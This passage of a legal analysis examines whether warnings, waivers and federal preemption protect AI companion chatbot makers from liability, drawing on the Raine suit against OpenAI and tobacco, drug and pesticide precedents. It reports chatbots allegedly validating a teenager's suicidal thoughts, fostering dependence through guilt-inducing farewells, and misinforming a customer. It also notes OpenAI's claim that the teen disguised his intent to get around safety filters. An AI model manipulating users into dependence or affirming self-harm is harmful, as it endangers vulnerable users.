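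A new warning can also count against a company, since it suggests that the company knew of the danger. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the earlier product was defective. But California's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in a strict-liability case, *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT after Adam Raine's parents sued, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The parents' lawyers may try to use those controls as proof that a safer design was possible.

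### A good label on a dangerous design

A warning is a defence to only some of the claims in a typical chatbot lawsuit. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* contains four product claims: design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Even a perfect warning might not defeat the two design claims.

The older rule protected companies more. Under comment j of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), which is also the source of the heeding presumption, a product with a warning is neither defective nor unreasonably dangerous if it is safe for people who follow the warning. A companion chatbot that advised users to stop after an hour might therefore count as safe even if it then urged them to stay.

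Comment l of the *Restatement (Third)* (1998) takes the opposite position, that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". If a company can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The drafters reasoned that some users never see a warning, some don't pay attention and some aren't motivated enough to follow it. The experiments on chatbot banners and phone apps give that reasoning some support.

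The Texas Supreme Court followed comment l in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger wheel, and the tyre exploded and injured him. The tyre's label warned against exactly this and showed an explosion throwing a worker into the air. The court still upheld the jury's finding of a design defect, because competitors already used a stronger ring of wire at the edge of their tyres.

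How comment l would apply to a companion depends on what counts as a reasonable alternative. A company could remove a farewell that makes users feel guilty without making the companion much worse for anybody, so a warning about such farewells would be a poor defence. Warmth is a harder case, because the company could argue that a cold companion is a different product, not a safer version of the same one. If a court agreed, the law might require only a good warning about the remaining risk. But the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a company could reduce attachment without removing all the companion's warmth.

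California plaintiffs can prove a design defect in two ways, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's analysis of the Raine case. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its risks outweighed its benefits. A warning may weaken the first argument, because someone who has read that a companion chatbot fosters dependence can't easily claim to be surprised when it does. It should matter less to the second, where a jury weighs the design against a safer one.

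### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

OpenAI's November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit relied on two kinds of notice: the safety messages Adam had received and the terms of use he had allegedly broken.

OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", according to Insurance Journal. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reported OpenAI's argument that he had disguised his intentions to get around the safety filters. In a passage Futurism quoted, OpenAI attributed any harm "in whole or in part" to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI would owe nothing if a jury blamed his misuse for all of the harm, and California's rule would reduce the award if the jury blamed it for only part.

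The two sides disagree about what the chat records show. According to Tyson & Mendes, the parents' complaint alleges that ChatGPT never recommended that Adam seek help, although OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) replies that the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and says the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. If both counts are right, there was roughly one referral for every three or four flagged messages.

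Neither the user nor a parent would learn from even 100 crisis referrals that ChatGPT itself might validate suicidal thoughts or become hard to give up, so the referrals don't count as a risk warning. They are better evidence that OpenAI took some care and that one more message might not have changed what happened.

The argument about terms of use has a different weakness, which is that companies generally have to plan for misuse they can foresee. It is easy to foresee that teenagers will use a popular app in breach of its age rules. OpenAI said that Adam broke the terms by using ChatGPT while underage, according to Futurism. But the complaint alleges that the company let teenagers buy a subscription without requiring age verification or a parent's consent. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

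If Adam deliberately got around the safety filters, that would help OpenAI more than his age would, because the company had at least tried to prevent that kind of use. The jury would then have to decide whether filters that a distressed 16-year-old could get around were good enough, which is a question about design that a clause in the terms of use doesn't settle.

### Terms of use, waivers and disclaimers

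A warning describes a danger to users, while a waiver is an agreement to give up the right to sue over it. Companies often put both in the same document, but courts treat them differently. Under section 18 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a waiver or disclaimer doesn't bar or reduce an otherwise valid product-liability claim for personal injury.

That rule covers new products, and courts haven't settled whether every chatbot counts as a product. Many states enforce clear waivers of liability for ordinary negligence in services such as gyms, so a chatbot company's terms of use might protect it more if a court treated the chatbot as a service.

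Terms of use can also move a dispute out of court. A mother told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family into private arbitration. She said the company relied on terms her son had accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. The company denied asserting such a cap in her case. Children can usually cancel their contracts, so a company takes a risk when it relies on terms a teenager accepted.

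Correct information elsewhere on its website may not protect a company whose chatbot gives a wrong answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Another page on the site gave the correct rule, that he couldn't. As Blanchard and colleagues describe, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. Moffatt won about 800 Canadian dollars.

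This was a small-claims decision in British Columbia about money, so it doesn't bind American courts in injury cases. But a companion company would face a similar objection if its website warned about dependence while its chatbot told users they needed nobody else. Blanchard and colleagues point out that companies post disclaimers about the same systems they advertise as reliable, and that the advertising can undo the doubt a disclaimer is meant to raise. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October, as Bernard and Hendrix reported, are attacking its claims about safety, and a small-print warning would be a weak defence.

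New York has ruled out some contractual defences in cases involving children. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, S9051B voids any contract term that waives liability for breaking that law, makes the liability harder to enforce, or shifts it to someone else in exchange for using the service. So a company can't make parents agree to bear the cost if its companion chatbot flatters their 14-year-old in a way the law prohibits. The ban doesn't cover an adult's ordinary negligence claim.

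Other states have considered similar rules. In *Common Chatbot Provisions*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) found legislation from New York, Virginia and Washington with provisions on liability that companies can't disclaim. Another New York bill, S7263, concerns chatbots that give advice reserved for licensed professionals. It would stop companies from disclaiming liability merely by telling users they are talking to a non-human system, so an AI disclosure would have almost no value as a defence to those claims.

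A company that the law bars from making users waive their claims can still use its warnings as evidence. It can show the jury what the user read and argue that the user understood the risk.

### How a label protected cigarette companies

Congress passed the first federal cigarette-labelling law in 1965. Its stated aims were to inform the public about the dangers of smoking and to protect commerce from conflicting labelling rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009). Companies had to print a warning on every pack. In exchange, no state or federal agency could require another health statement on the pack, or any in advertisements for properly labelled brands.

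The ban that kept the Federal Trade Commission from requiring statements in cigarette advertising was due to expire in mid-1969, and the agency proposed requiring a warning. Congress then passed a new law that strengthened the pack warning but kept the agency from requiring one in advertisements for two more years. The law also reworded the clause on state law so that states could impose no "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes.

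In *Cipollone*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the new wording in the 1969 law preempted claims that later advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings. The 1965 clause had stopped legislatures and agencies from requiring new statements, but it didn't mention lawsuits. The 1969 law banned state "requirements", and the main opinion reasoned that this covered lawsuits too, because a jury that awards damages for a missing warning is in effect requiring the company to give one.

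Despite the label, smokers could still sue the companies over broken promises, false statements of fact and conspiracies to hide evidence. Four justices took this middle position, three wanted to allow all the claims and two wanted to bar them all. A lower court had also ruled that federal law didn't preempt the claim that the companies should have designed a safer cigarette, although that claim failed for other reasons. Cipollone's family dropped the case later in 1992 without collecting any money.

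In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that smokers could sue over allegedly deceptive descriptions of cigarettes as "light". A company that prints the required warning can therefore still be liable for misleading people in other ways.

### Drug labels and pesticide labels

Federal approval of a warning doesn't automatically protect the company that uses it. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into a vein and some of it reached an artery. The label warned that the drug could cause gangrene and lead to amputation if it entered an artery. But it didn't specifically warn about direct injection, and giving the drug through a drip would have almost eliminated the risk.

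The jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, before a reduction for an earlier settlement. In *Wyeth v Levine* (2009), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court let her claim stand even though the FDA had approved the label. The agency's rules allowed the company to strengthen a warning without prior approval, and there was no evidence that the agency would have rejected the change. Congress had also written a preemption clause for medical devices but not for prescription drugs.

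The label in Levine's case warned of the right danger but was still inadequate, because it left out the safer way to use the drug. A banner that says a companion "can foster dependency" similarly doesn't tell users how to use it more safely.

In June 2026 the Court reached the opposite result for pesticides. John Durnell blamed his cancer on about 20 years of using the weedkiller Roundup, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without that warning, and the manufacturer, Monsanto, couldn't change it without the agency's permission. Federal law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Court held 7–2 that this clause preempted Durnell's claim, as Holland & Knight (2026) reported.

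| Product | Control over the warning | Express limit on state requirements | Result for failure-to-warn claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, advertising after 1969 | Congress set the pack warning | Yes | Preempted |
| Phenergan | The company could strengthen it before approval | No | Allowed |
| Roundup | The company needed approval to change it | Yes | Preempted |
| AI companions | Mostly the company, within state law | Apparently none | No similar federal bar |

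Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects companies in other regulated industries to rely on the decision if a similar statute covers them. Chatbot companies would need Congress to pass such a statute first.

### Could Congress do the same for chatbots?

Federal chatbot bills differ in how far they would override state law. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI products. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states pass stronger protections for users. The SAFE Bots Act, introduced in the House that December, would require companies to tell children that a chatbot is an AI and to prompt them to take breaks. As introduced, it would also override state laws that cover the same matters.

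Under a law like the House bill, a modest notice could give companies a lot of legal protection. A company that gave the required AI disclosure might argue, as cigarette makers did, that a jury can't also demand a warning about dependence. Whether that argument worked would depend on how courts read the phrase about "matters", since a risk warning and an AI disclosure convey different things. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence saying that the law does not affect damages claims.

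A company might get more protection for a therapy chatbot than for a companion chatbot. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval for medical devices overrides additional state requirements. If the agency approved a chatbot to treat depression this way, patients might be unable to sue over its label. Most AI medical devices reach the market through easier routes that give companies much less protection from lawsuits.

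Under section 4 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a jury can consider whether a company complied with a safety law, such as a state's warning requirement, but compliance doesn't prove that the product was safe. If New York passed A9317, displaying the banner could help a company's defence but wouldn't make it immune from liability.

OpenAI may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Courts haven't settled whether it covers chatbot-generated text, and a warning wouldn't affect the answer.

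### What a warning is worth to the company

An invented example shows how much a company could save from a warning that helps hardly anyone. Suppose a companion chatbot harms 100 people a year, 10% of them sue successfully, and each successful case costs the company $5 million. The company expects to pay:

100 × 10% × $5 million = $50 million

Now suppose that a warning prevents two of the 100 harms and cuts the success rate to 6%:

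98 × 6% × $5 million = $29.4 million

The company saves $20.6 million. Only $1 million of that comes from preventing two harms (2 × 10% × $5 million). The other $19.6 million comes from paying fewer of the people who are still harmed.

If each harm costs its victim $5 million, the warning leaves users as a group worse off. By preventing two harms a year, it cuts their total losses from $500 million to $490 million. But their compensation falls by more, so their uncompensated losses rise from $450 million to $460.6 million. The warning would have to prevent at least five harms a year to make users as a group better off.

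The warning can also make a safer design less attractive to the company. Suppose a design change costs $15 million a year and prevents 40% of harms without affecting the success rate of the remaining lawsuits.

| Situation | Payments before the design change | Payments after it | Saving | Worth $15 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Warning cuts the success rate to 6% | $29.4 million | $17.6 million | $11.8 million | No |
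| Warning leaves the success rate at 10% | $49 million | $29.4 million | $19.6 million | Yes |

In the second row, a company that cared only about money would post the warning and keep the more dangerous design. About 39 people a year would be harmed who would have been safe with the design change. The third row is roughly the result comment l is meant to produce, if the successful lawsuits are all about design. The warning still prevents two harms, but the company can't use it to avoid paying for the rest.

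Real companies have other reasons to improve their products, including bad publicity, regulators and concern for their users. The success rates are also guesses, and nobody has published an estimate of how much a chatbot warning would change them.

### Do warnings get in the way of stronger measures?

Some legal scholars think that the second row describes what often happens. *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations* (Latin, 1994) argued that people can't notice, remember and act on all the warnings they encounter, however well companies write them. Latin wanted courts to hold manufacturers responsible for unsafe designs even when the warning was good. Otherwise a company can pass the cost of predictable errors to the people who make them.

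Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that requiring disclosure appeals to lawmakers because it looks like action, costs the government almost nothing and offends few people. Most people don't read or use the information, so the problem remains, but legislators feel less pressure to do something harder.

The cigarette laws fit this criticism well, because Congress required a label and, in the same laws, stopped agencies and states from requiring warnings in advertisements. The chatbot laws fit it less well, since New York added design rules for children within a year of its first disclosure law taking effect. For adults, though, disclosure may remain the main rule for a long time.

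Warnings are also easier to defend than Latin or Ben-Shahar and Schneider might suggest, because some risks come with something that people reasonably want. A housebound adult may decide that an evening conversation with a companion is worth some risk of dependence, and a warning leaves that choice open while a ban on warmth in chatbots would not. This argument is strongest for adults who get clear information early, and weak for features that nobody would choose, such as a farewell that makes users feel guilty for leaving.

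The other reply is that a company has a reason to disclose what it knows about a risk if it risks paying damages for hiding it. A chatbot company, unlike a legislator, can see how many users try to leave and come back within minutes. The U.S. Supreme Court said similarly in Levine's case that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does and that lawsuits can uncover hazards the agency has missed.

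That incentive works only if warning users gives the company some protection. In the third row of the table, the warning saves the company just $1 million a year, and the company might lose more than that if the warning scared off subscribers. Courts could preserve some of the incentive by letting a specific, timely warning defeat claims that the company failed to warn, while giving it little weight against claims that the product was badly designed. A company that published what its own records showed about dependence would then be safer from lawsuits for hiding the danger, but it would still have to defend the design of the farewell.
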